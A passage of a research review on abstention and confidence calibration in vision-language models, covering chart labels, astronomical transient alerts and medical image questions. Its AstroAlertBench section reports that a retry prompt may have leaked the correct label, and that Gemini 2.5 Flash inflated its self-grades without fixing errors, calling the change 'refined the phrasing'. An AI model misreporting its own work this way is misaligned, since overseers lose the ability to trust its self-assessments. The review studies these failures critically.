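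Models detect faulty questions more often than faulty images. With the stricter prompt and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 79% of the science questions that the team had rewritten to ask for unavailable information, but on only 26% of those where the team had masked or cropped the image. Pramono and colleagues found a similar difference with unanswerable questions about videos and images, where the typical model detected an impossible question about four times as often as missing visual evidence. A blurred label is the harder kind of problem to detect, because the question makes sense and most of the figure is intact.

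He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, compared how models answer questions with how they judge whether questions can be answered. Their September 2026 test has 300 questions about unedited photographs. Half are unanswerable, usually because the object asked about is too small or partly hidden. In one condition, each model received only the image and the question. In the other, it had to say whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image.

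| Model | Abstains on unanswerable questions when simply asked | Rejects unanswerable questions when asked to judge | Accepts answerable questions when asked to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3% | 68.0% | 81.3% |

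The last column matters as much as the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected nearly every unanswerable question, but it also rejected more than 60% of the answerable ones, which is close to refusing everything. When asked to judge whether questions were answerable, GPT-5.4 mini was right about 90% of the time on both kinds, but without that request it abstained on only 12% of the unanswerable ones. Counting was especially difficult. Every model abstained on fewer than 13% of the unanswerable counting questions when not asked to judge them, which is a warning for anyone who uses a model to count cells or particles.

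A user can therefore ask whether the label is readable before asking what it says. The check should also include a few readable labels, because a model like Claude Haiku 4.5 would look excellent on unreadable labels alone. Neither this test nor SciFigBench includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro behave differently from each other, which is a good reason not to assume that a newer model behaves like either.

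### Do the models already "know"?

He and Chen also looked for signs of answerability inside two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B. They recorded each model's hidden activations h after it had read the image and question but before it wrote anything. They averaged these activations over answerable training questions and over unanswerable ones, and drew a line between the two averages. Each new question then gets a score for its position along that line:

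z = (h − c) · d / σ

Here c is the midpoint between the averages, d is the direction from "unanswerable" to "answerable", and σ puts the scores on a standard scale. A question with a positive score falls on the answerable side.

These scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90 in the 3B model and 0.94 in the 7B model. He and Chen took the direction d from prompts that asked for a judgement, but the scores come from activations recorded while the models were simply answering, so the two tasks seem to share a representation of answerability. Yet when the 3B model was answering, it abstained on only 13% of the unanswerable questions.

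The signal behind this result must come from combining the question with the image, because classifiers that used only one or the other scored about 48%, close to chance. He and Chen had also removed questions whose answerability a classifier could guess from the text, so the wording of the questions doesn't explain the result.

A classifier can still find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. The shared direction makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because He and Chen derived it from the correct labels rather than the model's judgements.

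The signal may also not be general. When He and Chen trained a fuller version of their classifier on the 3B model, it separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.93 on their own photographs, but only 0.57 and 0.58 on two other collections, which included tables, geometry problems and altered photographs. The classifier may have learned to detect objects that are too small or hidden rather than missing evidence in general. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) supports this reading. It reports that in InstructBLIP, an older open model, neither uncertainty scores nor classifiers on the activations worked reliably across different kinds of unanswerable question.

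The evidence therefore supports only the claim that some open models represent internally that some kinds of visual evidence are missing, and answer anyway. GPT-5.2 may do the same with blurred labels, but only OpenAI can inspect its activations.

### Steering and training

If a model represents missing evidence but doesn't act on it, changing its activations might make it abstain. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, tried this on LLaVA-1.6, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a small number of active features, to find features typical of correct abstentions and of correct answers. While the model read the prompt, they changed its activations to

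h′ = h + g · α · (u − w)

where u is the combined direction of the abstention features and w that of the answering features. The strength of the change is α, and g varies between 0 and 1 according to how active the abstention features already are.

The table shows the results on UNK-VQA, a collection of altered photographs and questions, in a version that offers "Unanswerable" as an option.

| Method | Correct on answerable questions | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Harmonic mean |
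|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2% |
| Prompt that encourages abstention | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5% |
| Reject answers with low P(True) | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
| Steering | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7% |

The harmonic mean is high only if both rates are high, so it penalises blanket refusal. By this measure, the prompt that helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in other tests did very badly with this weaker model. Steering scored highest of the four methods, but only slightly higher than asking the model whether its own answer was true. Steering also helped on questions that didn't match the image, but did less well than token probabilities when testers had removed the correct option. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single internal signal controls abstention.

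Training changes behaviour much more. He and Chen's method, Rep2Act, makes the model write a decision, "answerable" or "unanswerable", before its reasoning and answer. One part of the training penalty is

L = max(0, γ − s · (a − b))

where a and b are the model's raw scores for the two decisions, and s is 1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one. The penalty disappears only when the correct decision leads by at least γ. Another part trains the model to write reasoning and an answer that fit the decision, because models sometimes wrote "unanswerable" and then answered anyway.

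Rep2Act raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's share of correct decisions on He and Chen's photographs from 57% to 86%, with similar rates for answerable and unanswerable questions. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions with short answers, the model still abstained on only 28% of the unanswerable ones. Rep2Act barely changed accuracy on three standard tests of everyday images.

The improvement barely carried over to other kinds of question. On the two outside collections, correct decisions rose only from 53% to 57% and from 51% to 55%. The method generalises effectively according to He and Chen, who base this mainly on its score on one collection, which slightly exceeded GPT-4o's. But a laboratory that wants a model to admit when it cannot read chart labels should expect to train it on examples of such labels.

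### Does training for helpfulness cause this?

Both teams suspect that training discourages models from admitting that they can't read part of a figure. Oamen and colleagues suggest that people who rate replies during training prefer definite answers, and He and Chen suggest that training overwhelmingly rewards answering. The explanation is plausible, and it fits the large effect of prompts, since a model that abstains when told to must have some ability to do so. However, neither team compared the same model before and after such training, and Oamen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark can't separate pressure to follow instructions from limits of vision.

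Some evidence counts against the simple version of this explanation. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are both commercial assistants trained to be helpful, but their admission rates differ by 63 points. LLaVA-1.5 learned from example answers without any reinforcement learning from human ratings, and in He and Chen's tests its two versions abstained on fewer than 1% of unanswerable questions. Models can therefore have this problem without being trained on human ratings, and training on example answers that never include a refusal might be enough to cause it.

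Studies of text models also show that training can improve or worsen abstention. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning can erode abstention, but also that fine-tuning on examples of refusal can teach it. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that instruction tuning made smaller Gemma models abstain more often on questions they should have answered, even as their accuracy rose. Reinforcement learning can also help if it rewards justified refusals. It helped with text questions in *Abstain-R1* (2026), and in *PROGRESSLM* (2026) it helped a small vision-language model recognise when images didn't show how far a task had progressed.

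A better explanation may be that training teaches models to give the kind of reply the prompt seems to call for. A question about a legend entry seems to call for a label, while a question about whether the entry is readable allows a "no". Saadat, Aziz and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *VisionTrap*. They asked models unanswerable questions about fictional characters and told them to return 5 if the answer was uncertain. GPT-4.1 did so 14% of the time when it also had four answers to choose from, and 79% without them. LLaVA went from 0% to 95%. But the prompt without the four answers still asked for an option number, and 5 was the only one it mentioned. With that prompt, LLaVA also declined 97% of 1,000 ordinary, answerable questions, so it was probably following the format rather than recognising its limits.

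This explanation also needs a proper test. A developer could show one model the same set of labels, some readable and some too blurred to read, before instruction tuning, after it, and after training on human ratings, using the same prompt each time. If training for helpfulness is the cause, then after one of those steps the model should admit less often that it can't read the blurred labels, while its accuracy on the readable ones stays about the same.

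## How well do models judge their own readings of telescope images?

Astronomers have far more images to check than people who extract labels from charts. A survey telescope photographs the same patches of sky repeatedly to catch changes, such as an exploding star. Software subtracts an older reference image from each new one, and whatever remains in the difference image becomes a candidate. The Zwicky Transient Facility (ZTF) scans the northern sky and sends an alert for every source above a set threshold in the difference image, whether the likely cause is an explosion, a variable star or a moving object. Bulmus and Stoppa (2025), in *Teaching Gemini to spot exploding stars with just a few examples*, report that the new Vera C. Rubin Observatory is expected to produce 10 million alerts a night.

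For each candidate, an astronomer or a program looks at three small cut-outs, from the new image, the reference image and their difference, and first decides whether the detection is real. A real source usually leaves a round spot in the difference image that is entirely bright or entirely dark. A cosmic ray leaves a streak, and two slightly misaligned images leave a spot that is half bright and half dark. The astronomer or program then decides what the source is. A new point of light on a galaxy suggests a supernova. An existing source that has changed in brightness may be a variable star or an active galactic nucleus (AGN), the bright centre of a galaxy with a black hole that is pulling in matter. A point that appears once on empty sky may be an asteroid.

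Specialised neural networks already make the first decision in milliseconds, with more than 98% accuracy in many cases, but they return only a number. A vision-language model can also explain its decision, and it can then be prompted to grade that explanation.

### Fifteen examples and a self-assigned grade

In *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025) tested whether Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, could classify transient candidates as real or bogus. They gave it written instructions and 15 examples per survey, each with three image cut-outs and an astronomer's explanation. Gemini correctly classified 91.9% of 2,000 candidates from the ATLAS survey, 93.4% of about 3,200 from MeerLICHT and 94.1% of 2,000 from Pan-STARRS.

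Most of Gemini's mistakes on MeerLICHT were false alarms. It found 98.7% of the real sources, but 12.3% of the detections it called real were bogus. Together with the overall accuracy, these figures imply that about 44% of the candidates were real and that Gemini accepted about 11% of the bogus ones as real. A live survey has a much higher share of bogus detections. If only 1% of a survey's candidates were real and the error rates stayed the same, more than nine out of ten "real" verdicts would be wrong. Confidence scores calibrated on the MeerLICHT collection would therefore be far too high for that survey.

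In a separate step, Gemini graded its own explanations from 0, a complete hallucination, to 5, a perfectly coherent description. Explanations of wrong classifications tended to get lower grades, both on a sample of 200 candidates and on the full MeerLICHT collection. Bulmus and Stoppa conclude that the grades are a good indicator of when the model is likely to be wrong. But they present the evidence as histograms, without an AUROC or an error rate at each grade, so a reader can't tell how many correct classifications an astronomer would have to recheck to catch most of the wrong ones.

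Twelve astronomers graded the explanations of the same 200 candidates on the same scale. Few other tests compare a model's self-grades with expert grades for the same text. The astronomers' average grade was above 4, and they also gave lower grades when the classification was wrong. Stoppa's slides, *Multimodal LLMs* (2026), describe Gemini's grades as "more extreme" than the astronomers'.

### Where did the extra three points come from?

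Stoppa and colleagues also used the grades to improve the model's accuracy. They reviewed candidates with low grades, added a few of these hard cases to the examples and ran the classification again. Accuracy on MeerLICHT rose from 93.4% to 96.7%, which halved the number of errors. According to Stoppa's slides, this improvement took only two extra examples.

The team describes no separate test set, so they apparently measured the gain on the same collection that the hard cases came from. Gemini can't have gained three points by memorising two candidates out of 3,200. The longer list of examples probably doesn't explain the gain either, because going from 12 examples to 15 had raised accuracy by only about half a point. But the team chose the two cases after seeing where the model struggled on this collection, and it might make different mistakes on images from another telescope, or from the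 same one a year later.

A change in the model could also have contributed to the gain. About six months after the main experiment, the team repeated it with five new sets of 15 examples, after Google had updated the model under the same name. Accuracy averaged 96.2%, nearly as high as with the hard cases, although the team hadn't selected these examples for difficulty. The published account doesn't rule out a smaller update between the 93.4% and 96.7% runs. Even if the two examples caused the whole gain, the team may not have needed the self-grades to find them. It had correct labels for every candidate, so it could have added two misclassified ones at random, but it reports no such comparison.

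### Five classes instead of two

AstroAlertBench, a benchmark from May 2026, sets a harder task. It has 1,500 ZTF alerts, 300 from each of five classes: supernova, AGN, variable star, asteroid and bogus. The model receives the three cut-outs and 19 measurements, but no worked examples and no record of how the brightness changed over time. In a single reply, it writes three passages, grades each from 0 to 5, and then chooses a class. The first passage copies out some of the measurements, the second describes the model's evidence, and the third gives its leading interpretation and an alternative.

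The team tested eight models in 13 configurations, with reasoning switched on or off. Claude Opus 4.7 with reasoning was the most accurate at 60.6%, followed by GPT-5.4 with reasoning at 51.1%. All 13 configurations copied the measurements perfectly, so misread numbers don't explain the errors. The models predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

AGN account for a large share of the mistakes. No configuration recognised more than 7.3% of them, and the four most accurate configurations called more than 90% of them variable stars. AGN make up 278 of the 591 errors by Claude Opus 4.7 with reasoning. Of the supernovae, variable stars and AGN that this model labelled variable stars, 49% were variable stars. A model with good self-knowledge would therefore be about 50% confident when it answers "variable star" in this test. As with the dividing cells that pathologists could recognise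 only with a second stain, the input may lack the evidence needed for a better answer. The AstroAlertBench team suggests adding the brightness history.

The labels are also uncertain, because they come from another program, the classifier of an alert service called ALeRCE. According to *Transfer learning for transient search with small-field optical survey telescopes* (2026), that classifier sorts alerts into the same five classes using the same three cut-outs and additional data from the alert. It gave the AGN in the benchmark probabilities of only 86% to 90%, so if these probabilities are well calibrated, about one AGN label in eight is wrong, which is far too few to explain the models' results on AGN. But "accuracy" here means agreement with ALeRCE, which may also have used information that the models lacked. For example, the models' prompt didn't include the source's position on the sky,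 which would help separate stars in the Milky Way from distant galaxies.

### Modest models and useful grades

More accurate configurations gave themselves lower grades on average. Accuracy was 31.2 percentage points lower (standard error 10.0) for each additional point of average self-grade. AstroAlertBench interprets this as a sign that the most capable models are also the most self-critical.

Part of the slope comes from replies that hit the length limit. Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning, which had the lowest accuracy and one of the highest average grades, produced a usable grade and class for only 317 of the 1,500 alerts, and the team counted the rest as wrong. It was right on about 40% of the usable replies, compared with the published 8.4%. Calculating every configuration's accuracy from its usable replies alone shrinks the slope to about −20, with a standard error of about 8. The 13 points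 are also far from independent, since six of them are Qwen models, and companies may train their models to describe their own work in different tones.

A researcher with one model and thousands of alerts needs the model's grades to be lower on the alerts it gets wrong. The table gives the correlation between the average of the three grades and whether the class was right. A correlation of 0 means there is no linear relationship between the two, and 1 means a perfect linear relationship.

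| Model | Reasoning | Accuracy | Mean self-grade | Correlation with being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Off | 48.9% | 3.99 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 43.7% | 4.28 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | On | 51.1% | 4.19 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 36.3% | 4.36 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Off | 22.3% | 4.67 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Off | 25.5% | 4.64 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | On | 26.7% | 4.70 | 0.06 |
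| Qwen3.5-397B | Off | 35.0% | 4.78 | 0.06 |
| Kimi K2.5 | On | 49.3% | 4.49 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | On | 60.6% | 3.99 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | On | 41.9% | 4.89 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | On | 8.4% | 4.83 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | On | 44.3% | 4.74 | 0.00 |

For most configurations the standard error is about 0.03, so only the top four clearly have a useful signal, and even theirs is weak. If the grades of right and wrong answers each followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.25 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.64. Claude Opus 4.7 without reasoning was right on 53% of the alerts where its average grade was at least 4, and on 39% of the others. A researcher who accepted only the higher group would keep two-thirds of the alerts, and nearly half of those would be wrong. GPT-5.4 without reasoning had a slightly larger gap, with 44% right in the higher group and 28% in the lower,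 but it graded itself below 4 on only 36 of the 1,500 alerts.

### Why reasoning removed Claude's signal

With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.7 gained almost 12 points of accuracy, but the correlation between grades and correctness fell from 0.25 to 0.05. It was right on 60.7% of the alerts with high grades and 60.4% of those with low grades.

Claude graded its own answers as harshly with reasoning as without it, but with reasoning, its low grades no longer went to the wrong answers. The average grade was 3.99 in both modes, and about a third of the alerts got less than 4 in each. The published correlations imply that the grades were about equally spread out. These figures contradict AstroAlertBench's explanation that reasoning made Claude give uniformly high grades.

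The results for each class suggest a different explanation. Reasoning added 176 correct answers, 162 of them for asteroids, which Claude classified correctly 3% of the time without reasoning and 57% of the time with it. The number of misclassified AGN hardly changed. Without reasoning, Claude may have given lower grades to asteroids because it detected that something didn't fit. Reasoning would then have corrected many of the errors Claude could detect and left the AGN, which it confidently classified as variable stars. The correlation would fall even if Claude had become no worse at detecting its errors. Computing the correlation within each class would test this explanation and show whether the original 0.25 reflected anything more than a difference between easy and hard classes.

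### A second try at the doubtful alerts

A model's grade of its own answer is more convincing evidence of self-knowledge if the model can act on it. AstroAlertBench took 35 alerts that each of five configurations had graded below 4, showed the model its first answer and asked it to try again. A model with good self-knowledge should correct its mistakes and keep its right answers. The test excluded Gemini 2.5 Pro because it gave almost no grades below 4.

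| Model | Reasoning | Right at first | Right on retry | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Change in mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Off | 13 of 35 | 28 of 35 | 15 | 0 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | On | 18 of 35 | 28 of 35 | 10 | 0 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 | On | 16 of 35 | 19 of 35 | 6 | 3 | +0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 10 of 35 | 11 of 35 | 4 | 3 | +0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 6 of 35 | 6 of 35 | 0 | 0 | +0.43 |

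Claude corrected 25 errors without changing any right answers to wrong ones. After these corrections, its accuracy on the doubtful alerts was well above its accuracy on the alerts it had graded highly.

However, the retry prompt may have given the answer away. The team states that it did not reveal the correct class, but the sample prompt in the paper's appendix seems to reveal it. Next to the model's first answer, the prompt has a field called "target_class" with the value "asteroid", and the path of an image file in a folder named "asteroid". The paper uses "target_class" elsewhere for the correct label. If the other prompts had the same form, every model was shown the correct answer, and Claude may have corrected its mistakes by reading the label rather than by reinterpreting the images. Claude still got seven alerts wrong in each mode, so it can't have copied the label every time. In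 one published example, it justified a change from AGN to supernova by citing the distance between the source and its host galaxy. That may have been its real reason, or a justification for an answer it had already seen.

The test also lacks a comparison with alerts that the models graded highly. If a second look fixes just as many of those, the grades don't help to choose which alerts to retry. A better test would remove the label, retry equal numbers of alerts with high and low grades, and include an attempt in which the model doesn't see its first answer.

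The leak, if there was one, strengthens the conclusion only for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model kept the same 29 wrong answers but raised its average grade by 0.43. On one misclassified supernova, it gave the evidence a 5 instead of a 4, and its output described the change to its analysis as having "refined the phrasing".

### Astronomers who could say "don't know"

Five astronomers classified 15 of the alerts and, unlike the models, could answer "Don't Know". They chose it in 8 of their 75 classifications. If those count as wrong, the astronomers agreed with the labels 31% of the time. The best of them got 7 of the 15 right and Claude Opus 4.7 with reasoning got 8, a difference too small to mean much.

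The AstroAlertBench team contrasts the astronomers' "calibrated refusal" with the models' "blind confidence". For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave itself an average of 4.89 out of 5 but got only 6 of these 15 alerts right. The team argues that the refusals were informative because the astronomers' accuracy rises from 31% to 34% when refusals are left out. But refusals count as wrong answers, so leaving them out would raise accuracy even if the astronomers had refused at random. The team would have needed the astronomers' best guesses on the alerts they refused to find out whether they were more likely to get those wrong.

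The astronomers committed to a class 67 times and disagreed with the label in about two-thirds of those cases. Either they were overconfident or they were right more often than the labels suggest, and these data can't distinguish the two. Part of the contrast with the models also comes from the protocol, which didn't offer the models a "Don't Know" option.

### What a grade for reasoning can show

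The two studies' results seem to conflict, since Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades flagged its errors while most of the newer models' grades did not. Several differences between the tests could explain this.

Mistakes may be easier to notice when a model only has to decide whether an alert is real or bogus. If it calls a streak a real source, its explanation either mentions the streak and contradicts the verdict, or leaves it out and fails to match the image. A model that mistakes an AGN for a variable star, however, can describe everything in the image correctly and reason sensibly to the wrong class. Even so, the real-or-bogus decision in AstroAlertBench was not easy. Four-fifths of the alerts are real, so answering "real" every time would score 80%. Every configuration scored between 77% and 87%, and AstroAlertBench calls the task essentially solved on that basis. Claude Opus 4.7 with reasoning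 recognised only 63% of the bogus alerts, whereas Gemini 1.5 Pro, with its 15 examples, rejected about 89% of the bogus alerts from MeerLICHT.

The timing of the grade may matter too. Gemini graded finished explanations in a separate step, but in AstroAlertBench the models gave their grades in the same reply, before the final class. Error rates also differed, at about 7% on MeerLICHT and 39% or more in AstroAlertBench. The real difference between the studies' results may be smaller than it appears, since one reports histograms and the other correlations. Running one model on the same alerts with both kinds of grading would be a simple way to settle part of the question.

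Neither study measures calibration, because a grade of 4 is not an estimate of the chance of being right. AstroAlertBench defines a 4 as reasoning that is mostly coherent and grounded, and has models grade the quality of the reasoning and "not just" their confidence in the class. Like any rubric grade, a 4 can help to rank alerts, but it can be read as a probability only after someone has checked it against labelled examples.

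One of the three grades in AstroAlertBench could tend to be higher when the model is wrong. It rates the discussion of the alternative explanation, which is easiest to write well when a strong alternative exists, and that is also when the model is most likely to be wrong.

### Dwarf galaxies and a direct question about confidence

In *Do Vision-Language Models See Dwarf Galaxies the Way We Do?*, Tanoglidis, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to sort 43,677 candidates for very faint galaxies near the Milky Way into "Dwarf" and "Junk", using a panel of diagnostic plots for each, and to state its confidence. They compared its answers with the votes of 25 volunteers per candidate, much as in Galaxy Zoo's classification of galaxy shapes. The model did well on candidates where more than 85% of the volunteers agreed. Of those it called dwarfs, 95% matched the volunteers' verdict, and it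 found 89% of the dwarfs they identified.

The model's stated confidence rose with the share of volunteers who voted "dwarf", but the model gave a "High" rating to only 135 of the 12,599 candidates it called dwarfs. An astronomer who followed up only those 135 would examine about 1% of the possible discoveries and have little guidance on the rest. If anything, the model gave high ratings too rarely, whereas the usual problem is overconfidence.

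The team also ran the model ten times on each of 4,000 candidates and counted how often it answered "Dwarf". When they grouped candidates by the volunteers' votes, the model's average followed the votes closely, which they describe as good average calibration. But a user has only the model's output, so candidates have to be grouped by the number of "Dwarf" answers instead. Within these groups, the volunteers' votes ranged from very low to very high, though the average vote still rose with the number of "Dwarf" answers. Once someone has compared the two on a labelled sample, repeated runs can therefore help to estimate how many candidates in a large batch volunteers would accept, but they are a poor guide to which ones.

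## How well calibrated are models on medical and microscope images?

The tests on telescope images mostly produced grades and votes, which don't translate directly into a chance of being right. Medical researchers have more often scored confidence as a probability. The main medical results come from open models released by 2025 and one closed model, GPT-4.1 mini. They don't cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

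### Eight open models on radiology questions

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from three families on 2,012 questions about radiology images such as X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. The questions came from three standard datasets (VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019). A third were yes-or-no questions, and the rest were open-ended, such as which organ looks abnormal. To measure a model's confidence, the team sampled 20 answers to each question, used a small language model to group those with the same meaning, and calculated how much the answers agreed.

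| Model | Yes/no: accuracy | Yes/no: confidence | Yes/no: AUROC | Open: accuracy | Open: confidence | Open: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 74.0% | 96.4% | 0.586 | 47.2% | 80.8% | 0.695 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.6% | 98.0% | 0.551 | 52.5% | 92.5% | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.9% | 99.1% | 0.521 | 58.6% | 93.6% | 0.641 |
| InternVL3-2B | 69.6% | 85.7% | 0.693 | 48.4% | 73.2% | 0.782 |
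| InternVL3-8B | 78.2% | 91.0% | 0.663 | 53.7% | 76.1% | 0.764 |
| InternVL3-38B | 77.5% | 84.2% | 0.662 | 43.6% | 73.0% | 0.740 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 62.4% | 73.0% | 0.598 | 33.9% | 59.5% | 0.706 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 61.5% | 80.3% | 0.618 | 35.4% | 70.8% | 0.645 |

Every model was overconfident on both kinds of question, by 7 to 22 points on yes-or-no questions and by 22 to 40 points on open ones. The marking probably makes the overconfidence on open questions look slightly larger than it is. Another small language model marked open answers against the reference answers, and in a check weighted towards disputed cases, it accepted only 58 of the 77 answers that a human expert accepted. Correcting for this would raise accuracy by a few points, far too little to eliminate the overconfidence.

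Byun and colleagues found that larger models were no better calibrated. When they compared neighbouring sizes within each family, calibration improved with size in eight of fifteen comparisons and worsened in seven. On open questions, the largest model in each family also had a lower AUROC than the smallest. In the Qwen family, one reason may be that larger models more often give the same answer when asked the same question again. On nearly every yes-or-no question in SLAKE, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the same answer all 20 times, and about 20% of those answers were wrong.

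The team also tried six ways of asking models to state their confidence, and none helped consistently. Asking for three guesses with probabilities cut InternVL3-8B's calibration error (ECE) on open questions from 0.353 to 0.140, but raised Qwen3-VL-8B's from 0.363 to 0.420. Warning the models that they would be punished for confident mistakes made little difference for either one.

When the team asked InternVL3-8B for an answer first and a confidence in a second request, its ECE on open questions was 0.906, probably because of how the answers were marked. An overconfident model can have an ECE that high only if it is right less than 10% of the time, yet InternVL3-8B was right 54% of the time when asked for the answer alone. The first of the two requests didn't ask for a short answer, so the judge may have rejected longer replies that contained the right answer.

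In Byun and colleagues' results for Qwen3-VL on open questions, reasoning step by step before answering appears to help, although they conclude that it offers little or no benefit. With repeated sampling, reasoning first cut the 32B model's ECE from 0.351 to 0.223 and raised its AUROC from 0.641 to 0.771. The two smaller Qwen3-VL models also improved on both measures. The models generated 20 to 50 times as much text when they reasoned first.

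### What rescaling and a second signal added

Prompting helped much less than a simple correction after the fact. Platt scaling, a form of post-hoc calibration, fits two numbers, a and b, on labelled examples and replaces each confidence c with

c′ = σ(a · c + b)

where σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. For the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this lowered the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on yes-or-no questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones. The best prompt only got the average for open questions down to 0.356.

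Platt scaling did not change the AUROC because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. For Qwen3-VL-8B's stated confidence on yes-or-no questions, the AUROC remained only 0.600.

To change the order, Byun and colleagues added a hallucination score, h, which is meant to show how little an answer depends on the image. They sampled ten answers about the original scan and ten about a slightly altered copy, grouped them by meaning, and computed an entropy from the contrast between the two sets. They then fitted

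c′ = σ(a · c + b · h + d)

on labelled examples. In every fit, b was zero or negative, so a higher hallucination score never raised the confidence.

This raised the AUROC by an average of 5.3 points across the eight models, and by 7.3 points on open questions. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the AUROC of stated confidence on open questions rose from 0.710 to 0.771, which was also higher than that of sampled agreement alone. The benefit is less clear for InternVL3-8B. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.614 to 0.742, but agreement among 20 samples alone already reached 0.764, and the hallucination score also takes 20 samples. Combining agreement with the hallucination score gave 0.789.

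On yes-or-no questions, the hallucination score helped only some models, and the margin between a model's internal scores for "yes" and "no" was a better second signal. As few as 10 to 25 labelled examples gave most of the benefit, and the gains levelled off after 100 to 200. A laboratory could label that many images in an afternoon. The team tested the correction only on radiology questions similar to those used to fit it.

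### Confidence is weakest where accuracy is lowest

*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, June 2026) compared eight measures of uncertainty on twelve models, using 210 multiple-choice questions for each of eight imaging types: MRI, CT, X-ray, skin images, photographs of the retina, microscopy, endoscopy and tissue slides. The most accurate model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, answered 47% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4.1 mini answered 43% correctly.

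The probability of the chosen letter, one of the simplest measures, was among the best at separating right answers from wrong ones for eleven of the twelve models. Its AUROC was 0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 0.64 for GPT-4.1 mini.

The type of image often mattered more than the choice of uncertainty measure. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did best on MRI, with 69% accuracy, and its uncertainty was also most informative there. Its accuracy was 32% on tissue slides and 34% on endoscopy, and no uncertainty measure had an AUROC clearly above 0.60 on either. Results on microscopy were about the same as on retinal photographs, and slightly better than on tissue slides and endoscopy. Fazla and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is least useful where users most need a warning.

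Low accuracy by itself explains part of this pattern. Suppose each question has four options, and a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. To be right 32% of the time, it must know about 10% of the answers and guess the rest, so most of its right answers are lucky guesses. Even if its confidence perfectly separated known answers from guesses, it couldn't separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, and its AUROC would be about 0.65. At 69% accuracy, the same perfect separation would give 0.93. Real models also make systematic mistakes, which a better confidence measure might detect, but a low AUROC on tissue slides doesn't by itself show that the confidence measure is poor.

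The link between accuracy and AUROC also has exceptions. Across the eight imaging types, the correlation was at least 0.5 for 74 of the 96 combinations of model and measure, but about −0.5 for Molmo-7B's letter probability. Each correlation is calculated from only eight points.

The calibration errors in this study should be read with more caution than the AUROCs. Several of the measures have no upper limit, so the team rescaled each one to run from 0 to 1, using the values it took on a separate set of questions. The calibration errors therefore depend partly on this rescaling.

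### Taking away the right answer

Fazla and colleagues also tested what happens when none of the options is right. One question in their benchmark asks how severe diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes) is in a retinal photograph. The options are no disease, mild early disease, very severe disease, and an advanced form in which new vessels grow. Suppose the right answer is "mild" and the model chooses it.

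The team made two new versions of each question. One keeps all four options and adds a fifth, "None of the options is correct". The other replaces "mild" with that phrase, which then becomes the right answer. A model that recognises mild disease should choose "none" in this second version, and one that still picks a diagnosis should at least become less certain, because every remaining diagnosis fits the photograph badly.

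Adding the fifth option lowered the models' accuracy by 0.4 to 6.8 points. Removing the right answer lowered it by 12 to 33 points, and the models' uncertainty mostly did not rise to match. The table shows six of the twelve models, with changes in uncertainty given on the stretched scale, which here runs from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy, original question | Accuracy, right answer removed | Change in uncertainty, letter probability | Change in uncertainty, agreement of ten samples |
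|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0% | 31.4% | +2.4 | +11.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.0% | 30.7% | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | 39.3% | 11.7% | 0.0 | +6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.2% | 9.5% | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| MedGemma-4B | 37.2% | 6.4% | +2.1 | +0.9 |
| Molmo-7B | 33.9% | 1.6% | −28.3 | −3.5 |

When the right answer was removed, Molmo-7B almost never chose "none", and the probabilities it gave the answer letters suggested that it had become more certain. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is a partial exception to the general finding, because its ten sampled answers disagreed more often after the removal, and the calibration error of that measure rose by only 2.5 points.

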